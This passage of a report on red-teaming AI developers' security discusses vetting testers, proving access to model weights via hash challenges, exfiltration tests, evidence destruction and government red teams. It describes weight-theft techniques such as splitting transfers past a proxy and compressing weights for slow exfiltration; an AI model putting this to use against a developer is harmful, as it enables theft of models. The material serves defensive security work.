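But some thefts surely remain undiscovered. Of the six organisations, only FireEye is known to have noticed its own loss first. A customer alerted HackerOne after about 11 weeks. The FBI alerted Trenchant about two and a half years after Williams first contacted the broker. DigitalMint suspended Martino on April 3, 2025, when the Justice Department told it about the investigation, according to The Insurer's *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks*. He had begun betraying clients in April 2023. Mistral's weights appeared on a public website, and Anthropic announced its investigation in response to a report of unauthorised access.

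Most of these people were caught through their own actions or their buyers'. The leak of Trenchant's code was discovered because a broker outside the United States was offering the code for sale. A foreign intelligence service that bought model weights from a tester would use them itself and have no reason to resell them or post them online, so the FBI would have no tip to pass on.

### Limiting what each tester can reach

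Vetting lowers the chance that a tester is dishonest, while limiting access reduces what a dishonest tester can do. The two can be roughly compared using Nevo's illustration, in which each employee has a 2% chance of leaking the weights. If five testers have full access, the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Vetting that halved the risk from each person would lower this to 4.9%. Giving access to only one of the five would lower it to 2% without better vetting. Giving access to none would remove this risk, though the testers could still find or sell routes to the weights.

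If testers' decisions were independent, requiring two of them to act together would reduce the risk further, because the chance that at least two of the five are dishonest would be only about 0.4%. But people who commit crimes together choose each other, and they may well meet at work. Martin and Martino were colleagues at DigitalMint, and Goldberg came from another firm in the same business. The second person should therefore come from the developer, not the testing firm.

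Limits on testers' access also protect against theft and hacking, which vetting the testers does not. A burglar who takes a tester's laptop, or a state that breaks into a firm like FireEye, gets only what the tester could reach. A developer with limited time should therefore limit testers' access before vetting them, even though calling references is easier and makes less trouble for the engineers.

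Testers with narrow access may miss flaws that depend on several systems at once. Some people also need broad access, because someone has to administer the network, as Williams did, and someone has to read all the findings, as the HackerOne employee did. It makes sense to concentrate the most expensive vetting on those few people, such as the leader of the testing team, the author of the report and the members of the control team. A tester who spends a week trying to get past the front desk needs a proper identity check, but probably not a security clearance.

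## Proving that the weights were reached without copying them

Testers who reach the weights have to prove it without copying them. The proof should convince the developer but be of little use to a thief.

### Reading, sending and going unnoticed

A thief has to read the weights, send them out, and finish before anyone stops the transfer. Testers may succeed at one of these steps and fail at another, so the developer needs separate evidence for each.

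Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. Testers who only read the weights have got past the access controls, but they haven't found out whether these limits work.

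The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses mock data to test separately whether data can be sent out of a network. CISA (2023) describes an exercise at a large infrastructure organisation in which the agency's red team sent out one gigabyte of mock sensitive data and the defenders did not react. The organisation's security was mature by CISA's standards, yet its defenders reported no reaction to 10 of the 13 actions that the team took to provoke a response.

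CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a later exercise in which a proxy, a server that relays web traffic, probably blocked the team's first attempt to send out a gigabyte of data. The team then split the data into 100-megabyte blocks and got it out. Hours later, the defenders blocked the team's address and cut off its access to the machine. By then the gigabyte was gone, but they might have been in time to stop a terabyte transfer.

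CISA can only say "likely" about the proxy because its team could not fully see how the defenders responded and had no control team. Testers cannot prove on their own that nobody noticed them. The control team has to look in the defenders' records and write down when the first alert appeared, when somebody read it and when somebody stopped the transfer. These times can be far apart. In the same CISA exercise, security software blocked a phishing file and raised an alert that nobody read.

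### What each kind of proof is worth

| Proof | What it establishes | What a thief gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What one screen displayed, unless somebody edited the picture | Any passwords, file names or addresses in it |
| File listing | That the testers could see the files' names and sizes | Directions to the weights |
| Stored checksum | That the testers could read the checksum | Almost nothing |
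| Planted file | That the testers could read a file with the same protection as the weights | Nothing, if the contents are random |
| Sample of the weights | That the testers could read that part | That part, permanently |
| Full copy | That the testers could read everything | The model |

The danger also depends on how long the testers keep the proof, and on who else holds it, which may include a government.

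Screenshots are the one kind of evidence that a tester at Rapid7 needs in every penetration test. Secure Ideas (2021), another testing firm, writes that a screenshot of some file names, or of one or two records, is often enough. Under the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Post Exploitation* guide, testers should mask passwords or leave them out of the report, and hide anything sensitive in a screenshot so that no reader can recover it. A solid black box is safer than blurring, which software can sometimes undo.

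Under the same guide, testers may not download data regulated by law to their own systems. They may prove access only with details such as file permissions, file names and the number of records. Many of these laws protect personal data, but an AI developer could apply the same rule to its weights by contract.

For weights, though, file names are weak evidence of access. Many storage systems separate permission to list a folder's contents from permission to open the files, so a listing may come from an account that cannot read the weights. A stored checksum, a short value computed from a file and used to check that the file hasn't changed, is weak evidence for a similar reason. Developers often keep it next to the file, where testers can copy it without opening the weights.

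A planted file is probably the right choice for most tests, because nobody has to touch the weights. The control team puts a file of random numbers beside the weights, with the same permissions and encryption. Testers who can read this file could almost certainly have read the weights too.

The planted file must not have any alarms that the real one lacks. Anthropic's listed defences include honeypots, decoys that alert the defenders when somebody touches them. If the planted file is also a honeypot, the defenders may catch the testers there and wrongly conclude that they would have caught a thief reaching the real weights.

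Copying a small sample of the weights as proof is less harmful than copying customer records, each of which is sensitive on its own, because a few thousand weights out of a trillion are useless by themselves. But a sample that the testers choose may come from an old, incomplete backup, in which case it would not show that they could reach the full, current weights. If the developer then asks for a larger sample, the testers may end up holding enough of the weights to be a security risk.

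### An illustration with one trillion parameters

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and the developer stores each in one byte, so the file is about one terabyte. The testers believe they have taken over an account that can read the file.

The control team sends them a random number that nobody has used before. On the developer's own machine, the testers run a program that puts this number in front of the weights and computes a hash of the whole sequence. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long, that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. The testers send back

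*h* = H(*r* ‖ *W*),

where H is the hash function, *r* the random number and *W* the weights, and the two bars mean that one follows the other. An engineer who already has access to the weights does the same calculation, and the results should match.

At one gigabyte per second, reading the file takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The testers can't use a stored checksum instead, because the right answer depends on a number created after the developer stored the checksum.

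The random number has to come before the file in the hash input. Many hash functions read a file from beginning to end and keep only a few dozen bytes of intermediate results as they go. If the number came last, someone who had saved those bytes from an earlier pass could finish the calculation without the file.

The program that hashes the weights should discard each piece after processing it, so that no second copy ends up on a disk. If the weights are encrypted in storage, the program has to hash the decrypted version, because hashing the encrypted version would prove only that the testers could read data they couldn't use.

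Access rules can complicate the exercise. Anthropic requires any employee who needs the weights to get time-limited approval from a second person. If the control team approved the testers' request itself, the testers would skip one of the defences they are supposed to test. A developer that follows RAND's fourth security level, which keeps outsiders away from the weights altogether, would stop the testers once they reached an account with access to the weights and have an employee run the hashing program from that account. This is sensible at lower levels too, because an account that can hash the weights can usually copy them. The control team also has to check the logs for copying, because the hash cannot rule it out.

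If reading a whole terabyte would slow down other work, the control team can instead ask for hashes of 100 small blocks, each with its own fresh number. It picks the blocks at random and names them only when the testers are ready. Testers who could read just 90% of the file would have a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.003%, of being able to read all 100 blocks. However, reading the entire file gives the defenders a fair chance to notice the access.

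To test whether a thief could send the weights out, the testers generate one terabyte of random data and send it to a server that the developer controls. At 100 megabits per second, this takes about 22 hours. Random data is a good substitute because a thief would probably encrypt the weights first, and encrypted data looks random. The testers should send it from the same machine they used to read the weights. If they use a different one, they won't have shown that a thief could move the weights from the first machine to the second.

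### What a blocked transfer leaves open

If the defenders stop the terabyte transfer halfway, a thief might still succeed with a smaller file. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model to 1.15 bits per parameter. After a little retraining, its accuracy on a common test of knowledge was only 1.6% lower than the original's. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training, so a thief could easily do it.

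At that rate the trillion-parameter model would shrink to 144 gigabytes, which takes a little over three hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Spread over 30 days, the transfer needs less than half a megabit per second. The model in the experiment had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for one several hundred times larger, although Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress. A developer should therefore have the testers look for the smallest and slowest transfer that sets off an alarm, not just try one big file.

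A developer could also cap the total data that leaves a data centre, as RAND suggests. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever route they used. The paper adds that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress its model's answers and set a lower cap without cutting customers off. Testers would then need to look for ways out that the cap does not count, such as a portable drive, but would not need to try every way of hiding data.

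### Tests with invented records

Testers already use stand-ins for other kinds of secrets. When the tester at Rapid7 breaks into a server that holds credit card data, a script generates fake card data on that server. The tester takes only the fake data, because they consider it unethical to take real customers' details. The firm works this way unless the client specifies otherwise, so a developer should make sure its contract doesn't specify otherwise.

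*The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024), by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, gives a much fuller account of such a test. Over a week, testers tried to get personal data out of one of the department's cloud systems. They worked from a virtual machine inside the system, using an account with no special privileges, and installed no extra tools. They ran more than 100 tests with batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 invented records.

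The department's software did not block any of the tests, and its analysts did not recognise any as malicious. The testers extracted more than 30 million records, totalling over a gigabyte. Most of that data apparently left in the final test, when they tried to set off an alarm by sending a gigabyte without any of their earlier tricks, but nobody noticed.

This is better evidence of a failure to notice than CISA had, because the testers watched the department's security logs and incident tracking system throughout. The rules of engagement also allowed the department to disconnect the testers' machine at any time. However, when the testers imitated an infected machine and tried dozens of times to contact servers known to control malware, either the department or CISA blocked every attempt.

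The Interior Department agreed to add better detection rules by December 2024. Its Office of Inspector General said it would count the problem as fixed only after repeating the tests with good results. AI developers could usefully adopt the same condition.

Invented records kept real people's details out of the transfers, but the tests ran on a copy of the system, so those details were now stored in a second place. According to a footnote, the copy contained the same data as the original, and the department had supplied it to avoid disrupting its work, although an appendix places the tests in the production environment.

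It is also hard to tell how an AI developer would do in the same test. A gigabyte is only a thousandth of the file in the illustration, so defenders who miss a gigabyte leaving the network may well catch the whole file. On the other hand, encrypted weights have no pattern that software can search for in outgoing data, as social security numbers do, so the defenders would have to rely mostly on the amount of data and where it was going.

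### Weights recovered with OpenAI's permission

With OpenAI's approval, outside researchers recovered some of the weights of several OpenAI models from the models' answers to ordinary customer requests (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). They never entered OpenAI's network, and they recovered at most one layer of any model.

The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting anything and attacked only the five models the approval covered. They recovered the entire final layer of two old models, ada and babbage. When they checked the result with OpenAI, the recovered numbers were nearly identical to the real ones after a mathematical adjustment that the method requires. They then deleted all the attack data.

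For the other three models, including two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the width, a single number that gives a rough idea of a model's size. To protect the weights, they did not run the full extraction. (The paper reports in one sentence that the full extraction worked on all five models, but its abstract and results table both give the number as two.) OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

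A developer could ask its testers for the same kind of proof. The width was secret, so the researchers were unlikely to get it right unless their attack worked. OpenAI could easily check it, and a thief could do little with it. The deletion of the two recovered layers is harder to verify, because nobody can prove that no copy remains.

Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make it harder, and the researchers published only after the defences were in place.

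## Rules for storing, returning and destroying test data

When a test ends, the testing firm still holds screenshots, scan results, captured passwords and a description of a working attack route. Several published standards, written for government agencies, banks and shops, cover what testers should do with this material. An AI developer can copy many of the clauses into its own contract, but it will have to write its own on how long testers may keep data and how to confirm that they have deleted it, because the standards are vague on both.

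### What the standards require

Scarfone and colleagues' guide for NIST is advice for US government agencies, and other organisations may use it too. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) is also advice, for companies that handle payment cards, and supplements the Council's main standard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) is law for important financial firms and closely follows the ECB's TIBER-EU framework.

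| | Scarfone and colleagues | PCI Security Standards Council | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on collection | Appendix B: agree on them before the test | Section 5.3.1: take as little card data as possible, and never a whole database | Article 7(1)(g): collect data securely |
| Storage | Section 7.4.2: encrypt it and keep it apart from the everyday network | Section 5.3.2: encrypt, shorten or hash card data, or do not store it | Article 7(1)(g): store data securely |
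| Who may see findings | Section 7.4.2: people whose role requires it | Section 5.3.2: the client and anyone else the rules of engagement name | Article 4(2): those who need to know; Article 12(3): the defenders, after the attack |
| Log of testers' actions | Section 7.4.1: time, tester, machines, tool and command | Section 4.2.4: which card data testers reached, and how | Article 11(7): weekly progress reports |
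| Implants and accounts | Section 6.4.3: testers remove tools and files | Section 4.3.3: the client removes accounts; tools go at the end of the test | Article 7(1)(h): testers remove malware and shut down command channels |
| Restoring systems | Appendix B: agree beforehand what happens to files | Section 5.2.1: the report explains how to restore settings and check them | Article 7(1)(h): plan for backups that contain testers' tools |
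| Retention period | Section 7.4.2: set it in the test plan if no other rule applies | Section 5.3.2: "a period of time" | None |
| Deletion | Section 7.4.4: wipe or destroy media when nobody needs the data | Section 5.3.2: wipe card data at the end | Article 7(1)(g): delete captured passwords and keys, dispose of the rest |
| Proof of deletion | Section 7.4.4: in some cases, someone from the client checks | Section 5.3.2: agree on destruction procedures beforehand | Article 7(2): no duty to keep a record |

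Scarfone and colleagues give the most practical advice on storage in their 2008 guide. They say sensitive data on a tester's laptop needs its own login, separate from the one that opens the laptop, and that a tester who leaves the laptop in a hotel room should put it in the safe or secure it with a cable. A foreign intelligence service could easily get past a cable, so people testing an AI developer shouldn't take such data to a hotel at all. NIST has also replaced the encryption standard the guide cites, FIPS 140-2.

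The PCI Security Standards Council says testers who reach card numbers should tell the client immediately and record exactly what they reached and how. An AI developer could apply this rule to weights that turn up somewhere unexpected, such as an old checkpoint on a researcher's machine. The Council also lets testers keep card data if it is encrypted, though it advises against this. AI developers should not copy that rule for weights, because stolen weights cannot be cancelled and replaced as a stolen card can.

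The EU regulation has the most legal force, but it does not require a financial firm to keep proof that its testers deleted its passwords. Article 7(1) lists what the firm must ensure about its testers. Points (a) to (f) cover their insurance, experience and five references, point (g) covers deletion, and point (h) covers the removal of implants. Article 7(2) requires the firm to keep the testers' documents only for points (a) to (f).

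Article 9(11) requires evidence on the whole of Article 7(1), but the firm has to provide it before signing the contract, when the testers have nothing to delete and can only describe what they intend to do. The official attestation after the test doesn't have to mention clean-up either. Annex VIII asks for details such as the dates, the functions in scope and whether the firm used its own staff as testers. An AI developer could close this gap by holding back part of the fee until it has the clean-up records.

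The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* covers a similar British scheme, in which a test takes nine to twelve months on average. Under section 5, the firm gives the project a code name and writes minimum security requirements into the testers' contract. Under section 7.2.4, the control team keeps the final reports on likely attackers and the firm's weak points to itself until the whole exercise is over.

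The Bank's rules on sharing are harder to reconcile. Under section 5, the firm must remove details the regulator does not need for its analysis, such as system names and network addresses, before the regulator sees the reports. Under section 6.2, it must hand over all drafts and supporting information on request, and must not redact reports unnecessarily. So the firm has to work out which details the regulator needs. An AI developer's investors and customers usually need much less, perhaps only the dates of the test and whether the repairs are complete.

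### Cleaning up after the testers

Clean-up starts on the first day of the attack, when the testers begin an inventory of everything they create or change. In one of the PCI Security Standards Council's worked examples, an online clothing retailer has testers identify, at the end of each day, the accounts they created. If a tester leaves the project or forgets what they created, a daily list is at most a day out of date.

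The testers' activity log can't replace the inventory. It may contain thousands of commands, most of which changed nothing. Scarfone and colleagues also point out that a keystroke logger misses mouse clicks, so it might miss an account that a tester created by clicking through an administration page. For each item, the inventory should list the machine, the date, the tester responsible and how to undo the change, with a space for the name of whoever confirms its removal.

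After the attack ends and before the testers remove anything, the defenders should search for the testers' changes without seeing the testers' inventory. If the clean-up is urgent, they can search a copy of the systems instead. Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many changes both sides missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the testers list 40 changes and the defenders find 30, of which 24 are on the testers' list. The defenders found 60% of the changes the testers listed. If they were equally good at finding the changes the testers didn't list, their 30 are 60% of the total, which would be 50. The two lists together contain 46 different changes, so about four are still missing.

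The real number is probably higher, because a change that is hard for the defenders to find may also be easy for the testers to forget. The six changes that only the defenders found deserve attention regardless of the arithmetic, since a real intruder may have made one of them.

Next, the testers remove their implants and tools, the developer removes the accounts, and the defenders check that everything on both lists is gone. The EU regulation also calls for "scope and date kill switches", which presumably stop an implant from working outside the agreed systems or after an agreed date. These help when the testers can no longer reach a machine to remove an implant.

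The testers should shut down the command channel last, since they may need it to remove the implants. They should also keep renting the relay server's address for some months and record any connections. A forgotten implant will then contact their server instead of a stranger's, and the record will show which machine it is on.

Changes that the developer makes to its own defences for a test can also remain in place afterwards. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that administrators can configure monitoring systems to ignore the testers' network addresses, where this suits the goals of the test. The PCI Security Standards Council also advises clients to stop automatic defences from interfering with the test. If nobody reverses these changes, an intruder who later rents one of the testers' old addresses can attack without setting off the alarms. The inventory should therefore include changes made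 by the control team.

The developer also has to replace the passwords and keys that the testers could have read. Article 7(1)(g) of the EU regulation requires testers to tell the firm which accounts they compromised and to securely delete the passwords and keys. Testers only have to name the accounts, but they should do so before deleting anything, because afterward they may not remember which accounts need new passwords.

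All of this can be done before the joint exercises in which the two sides replay the attack, although the ECB prefers to leave clean-up until afterwards. The developer can change the passwords on the day the attack ends and give the testers new, limited accounts for the replay. If follow-up takes the full ten weeks allowed, this makes the captured passwords useless ten weeks earlier.

A developer that can't confirm a machine is clean should rebuild it, as OpenAI did with its research cluster in July 2026. A sensible rule would be to rebuild any machine on which the testers had administrator rights and the two lists disagree. The developer should rebuild from a copy made before the test, because later backups may contain implants. Labelling every backup from the test period would also help anyone who has to restore one years later.

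### Returning and destroying data

A tester can return a borrowed laptop or an access badge, but a tester who returns a document may have kept a copy. Testers will have much less data to delete if the developer lends them laptops and keeps the evidence on its own servers.

Deleting a file normally removes only the entry that records where the data is. The data stays on the disk until other data overwrites it, and recovery software can often find it. Scarfone and colleagues describe three stronger methods. Clearing prevents recovery with ordinary software, for example by overwriting the data. Purging also prevents recovery by a laboratory with special equipment, for example by exposing a magnetic disk to a strong magnetic field. Destruction means shredding, burning or melting the device.

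These definitions come from an early version of SP 800-88, NIST's guide to wiping storage media, which is now in its second revision. Securis' *Beyond the Wipe* (2025) argues that the revision requires organisations to run a continuing programme for destroying data, whether a device is in use or in a recycling bin. Securis sells data destruction and benefits if organisations think they need more of it, but the advice suits security tests because the evidence may be on a dozen machines by the time a test ends, and wiping one laptop leaves it on the others.

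Overwriting is less dependable on solid-state drives, which most laptops now use. These drives tend to write new data to fresh memory cells to spread wear, so the old data may remain in cells that the computer cannot reach directly. The drive's built-in erase command is better than overwriting if it works properly. Shredding the drive reliably destroys the copy stored on it.

Destroying an encryption key can make many copies of test data unreadable at once. If the testers encrypted 500 gigabytes of evidence with a 32-byte key, destroying every copy of the key makes all 500 gigabytes unreadable, including encrypted copies that nobody can find. But the method fails if a tester ever saved part of the evidence unencrypted, or if a backup of a tester's laptop includes the key. The encryption must also stay secure for as long as the evidence matters. That may be a few days for a password the developer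 has already changed, but it could be many years for model weights, which is one more reason not to let testers collect them.

Test data is hard to delete from backups because they often store a whole machine as one large file, and many companies make them impossible to alter so that ransomware cannot destroy them. A firm that keeps backups for 90 days may be unable to remove a single screenshot before then.

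A testing firm that stores evidence in the cloud does not control the disks, so it can't shred them. The provider may store several copies of each file, and many storage services can recover deleted files for days or weeks. If the firm encrypts the evidence before uploading it, with a key that the provider never sees, it can make every copy useless by destroying the key.

AI tools create another kind of copy. A tester who asks a chatbot to sort scan results or draft a report sends the data to the company that runs the chatbot, which may keep it under its own rules. If the client is an AI developer, that company may be a direct competitor. If the company trains a model on the data, deleting the stored conversation will not remove what the model has learned, and the only dependable remedy is to retrain the model without that data.

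AI developers can more easily than most clients let testers use a model that runs on the developer's own systems and forbid all others. A developer that does this should treat the stored conversations as test data too, because they may contain the same passwords as the testers' notes and more employees may be able to read them.

### What a certificate of destruction is worth

At the end of an engagement, the testing firm may sign a certificate stating that it has destroyed the client's data. The certificate gives the developer a named person to hold responsible, and signing it may prompt that person to look for copies. But the certificate's reliability depends on how thoroughly the firm searched, and a dishonest tester can sign one while keeping a copy.

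An inspection is better evidence that the data has been destroyed. Scarfone and colleagues mention that some organisations bar outside testers from accessing the data after they deliver the final report, and recommend that a qualified person from the organisation then check that the testers have wiped it. The inspector can examine the laptops that the testing firm presents but cannot find one that it leaves out.

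A useful certificate of destruction would list the devices, the method used on each, the date and any copies that still exist, such as backups that have not expired. The firm could sign once for the laptops and again when the last backup has expired.

The developer can also put a decoy password in the material it gives the testers and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. If the alarm goes off six months after the testing firm certified destruction, somebody probably still has a copy, though it may be a thief who took it before the firm deleted its own. The absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that every copy was destroyed.

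### Whether to keep the evidence

The testing firm and the developer both have good reasons to keep evidence after a test, such as checking the repairs. Scarfone and colleagues write that testers can verify a repair only by repeating the original test exactly, which is difficult if they have deleted their notes. The next year's testers can also learn from old reports, which the PCI Security Standards Council suggests they read.

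Auditors may also want the records. The current version of the PCI Security Standards Council's main standard, the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), is stricter about keeping them than the 2017 guidance. Requirement 11.4.1, as worded on Cloudaware's compliance site, includes keeping the results of tests and repairs for at least 12 months. The University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard* requires both the university's security office and the organisation it tested to keep final reports and repair results for three years.

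Test records can also help settle disputes. If a server fails during the test, a complete log can show that the testers did not cause it. If somebody steals the weights five months later, investigators will want to know whether the thief used the testers' route. A testing firm that has deleted all its records can't help them, and can't easily show that it wasn't responsible.

The case for deletion is that the evidence is useful to a thief for as long as anyone keeps it, and each extra holder or year adds to the chance of theft. Suppose again that each holder has a 2% chance per year of having the report stolen. If two organisations each keep it for three years, the chance that it is stolen at least once rises to 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. The expected harm grows more slowly, because the report is less useful to a thief once the developer has repaired the flaws it describes.

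Published advice conflicts on what testers should keep. The PCI Security Standards Council considers it good practice for them to retain evidence for a while and provide it on request, whereas some organisations that Scarfone and colleagues describe cut off testers' access as soon as they deliver the report. The second approach is better for tests of weight security. The developer already has to protect the weights, so storing the evidence on equally well-protected systems adds little risk, while a copy at the testing firm gives thieves a second target. When the testers check the repairs, the developer can let them read the old notes on its own machines.

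The developer could alter the log, which leaves the testing firm exposed in a dispute. The firm can protect itself by keeping a hash of the log, which will not match the hash of a changed version. A hash is no help if the developer claims to have lost the log, so the two sides could also leave an encrypted copy with a law firm and the key with someone else.

Different kinds of evidence should also be kept for different lengths of time. Nobody needs a captured password after the developer has replaced it. Raw scan results are useful until the testers have checked the repairs, and the report is useful until the next test or audit. The developer can keep simple figures, such as the number of flaws and the days taken to fix each one, for as long as it likes, because a thief could do little with them. Scarfone and colleagues recommend such figures for judging whether a security programme is improving.

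The contract should suspend every deadline if either side suspects a theft, so that nobody deletes evidence that investigators need. A government team may be unable to accept the deadlines, because public records law can require it to keep documents.

### Whether testers follow the rules

Testers may not follow an organisation's written rules. McGrew's teams found the old implants, and BlackBerry's researchers found the client data, years after NIST published its guide. Some testers therefore fell well short of these standards, but neither finding shows what share of testers comply.

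CREST's accreditation reviews how a firm says it protects data, but a firm with excellent procedures can still overlook a laptop that holds client data. An audit of compliance would have to start from finished tests. An auditor could pick 20 at random from a firm's records and check whether each client's data is still on the firm's servers, whether the accounts in the inventory still exist and whether the captured passwords still work. The auditor would need the clients' permission and would have to count clean results as carefully as failures.

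A regulator or industry group could publish the total clean-up results while keeping individual tests confidential. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) similarly presents lessons from recent confidential tests across the financial sector. AI developers could start by trying every password in the report from their last test to see whether any still works.

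## Government testers and what they keep

If a testing firm keeps a screenshot that it promised to delete, the AI developer can sue the firm or hire a different one next time. The developer has far less power over a government team, which may use attack methods it won't explain, store findings about several rival companies in one place, and have a legal duty to keep its notes. The same government may also buy the developer's models, regulate the company and spy on other countries.

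A developer might still want a government team for its classified knowledge of how states break into networks. Contractors mostly imitate publicly described attacks, so their tests may miss methods a foreign intelligence service would use.

A government team might reach the weights through a flaw in network equipment that only its agency knows about. If the team explains the flaw, the developer can close it, but the agency may lose a method it uses abroad. Otherwise, the developer learns that it has a flaw but not where. US agencies decide whether to disclose such flaws through an internal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the affected company has no vote.

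The developer would also have a record of the agency's secret method in its control team's network logs. The agency will therefore probably use only methods it is willing to lose, or ask the developer to destroy the logs.

### US military red teams

The US military has the most detailed public rules for state red teams. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (Instruction 8585.01) took effect on January 11, 2024. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, certifies each red team. US Cyber Command then authorises the team to work across military networks. The instruction overrides an older certification manual, CJCSM 6510.03 (February 2013), wherever the two conflict.

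The military's "trusted agents" do much the same job as a control team. They sign a non-disclosure agreement before they receive any information from the testers. They need permission to reveal when an operation starts or ends, or which targets, usernames and network addresses it involves.

Findings are shared much more widely than plans. The tested organisation reports them, along with its repairs, to Cyber Command, the headquarters that defends military networks, the NSA, the relevant commanders and its own leaders. The Pentagon's test office may receive them too. Red teams also share tools and techniques with each other.

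The instruction sets no limit on how long red teams may keep what they learn, but it requires the tested organisation to destroy its lists of the testers' network addresses and signatures (the traits that identify their tools), so that defenders don't recognise the same team next time. An AI developer should refuse such a clause, because the developer needs those lists to find implants the testers forgot to remove.

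In 2012 the DoD Inspector General found that red teams did not report their results effectively, and that the organisations they tested did not effectively track or fix the weaknesses. A second audit in 2020 found that the problem had persisted. According to Defense One's *Stop Hiding Vulnerabilities Found By Red Teams, Joint Staff to Tell Military* (2020), senior officials then agreed to make organisations report what they were doing about their red teams' findings. The 2024 instruction followed. Because findings now circulate widely, more offices can notice when nobody has fixed a weakness, but each office is also another place where a thief could steal the report.

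### Teams that stay for months

In most military exercises, a red team has only a week or two. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a report on fiscal 2023 by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes "persistent" operations that last much longer. In one, three red teams operated on military networks for about six months before and during two large exercises. With more time, they could search more quietly and find weaknesses that a short test would miss.

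The persistent teams hand over their access to other red teams, which play the enemy during the exercise. This saves the second team from breaking in again, but it keeps routes into the network open for months and leaves two teams responsible for closing them. An implant may stay in the network if one team assumes that the other has removed it. An AI developer could require the first team to remove everything before it leaves, then give the second team a new account that expires.

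DOT&E reports that commands almost always do better in later assessments, and it attributes this to the recommendations they receive. This is a good argument for letting a state team remember what it found. But DOT&E runs the programme, and its detailed reports on each command are classified, so outsiders cannot check how large the improvement is.

The office also says that military red teams have lost many of their experienced members and cannot match private salaries. A government tester who has studied one AI developer's network might therefore be working for a competitor a year later.

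The programme was still running when DOT&E reported on fiscal 2025, but the public may find it harder to follow in future. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the watchdog group POGO. The Pentagon said the removal was for operational security, although the files were still online in mid-August.

There is also a precedent for sending military testers into private companies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) requires contracts for cloud services to include testing by an accredited military red team. But such a clause does not guarantee access. DOT&E complained in its 2023 report that it could not independently assess commercial clouds because it had too little access to the providers' own infrastructure, even though the Pentagon's main cloud contracts required such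 assessments. If a customer as large as the Pentagon cannot get enough access, an AI developer that dislikes a government test can probably delay it for a long time.

### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

In a force-on-force exercise, a team stages a mock attack on a guarded nuclear site, using weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets. The attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs these exercises at each commercial nuclear plant in the United States about every three years.

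The attack plans and detailed results are Safeguards Information, a legal category for unclassified material that could help an attacker. The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 73.22, limits this material to people who need it and have passed a background check. They must keep it locked up and destroy it when they no longer need it. The rule even describes adequate shredding, with strips no wider than a quarter of an inch, well mixed. "No longer needed" is a vague deadline, but it applies to everyone who holds the material. (The NRC has been revising its security rules since an executive order in May 2025, so these details may change.)

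If the exercise reveals a serious weakness, the plant has to put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave. AI developers could adopt this rule almost unchanged. If testers reach the weights, the developer could block the route they used that same day and work on a permanent repair afterwards.

The NRC reports the results to Congress each year and publishes a version without details that would help an attacker. The public can still see how often plants fail the exercises.

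Secrecy rules have failed in similar exercises. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks shortly before a test in June 2003, and considered the results unreliable. The leak helped the defenders cheat rather than helping a thief, but it shows that people with a stake in the outcome may get hold of an attack plan.

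### What the NSA and the CIA lost

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. The most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017.

Many organisations had not installed the patch by May, when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England. In June the NotPetya attack used EternalBlue along with other methods and caused damage that the White House later estimated at about $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.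 Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

In 2016, Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the CIA, copied the agency's hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. Prosecutors said the leak had damaged the CIA's ability to collect foreign intelligence and cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Schulte received a 40-year prison sentence in 2024 for the leak and other crimes.

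An internal CIA review could establish only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. Employees had shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on portable drives. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely, so a single theft could include years of work. The reviewers wrote that if a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

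The two thefts show that governments can lose the kind of material their red teams would bring to a developer, even from secret networks run by people with security clearances. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and neither collection was a record of an authorised test or contained model weights. An AI developer should still assume that anything it gives a state team could leak, and decide how much detail to hand over on that basis.

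### Records law

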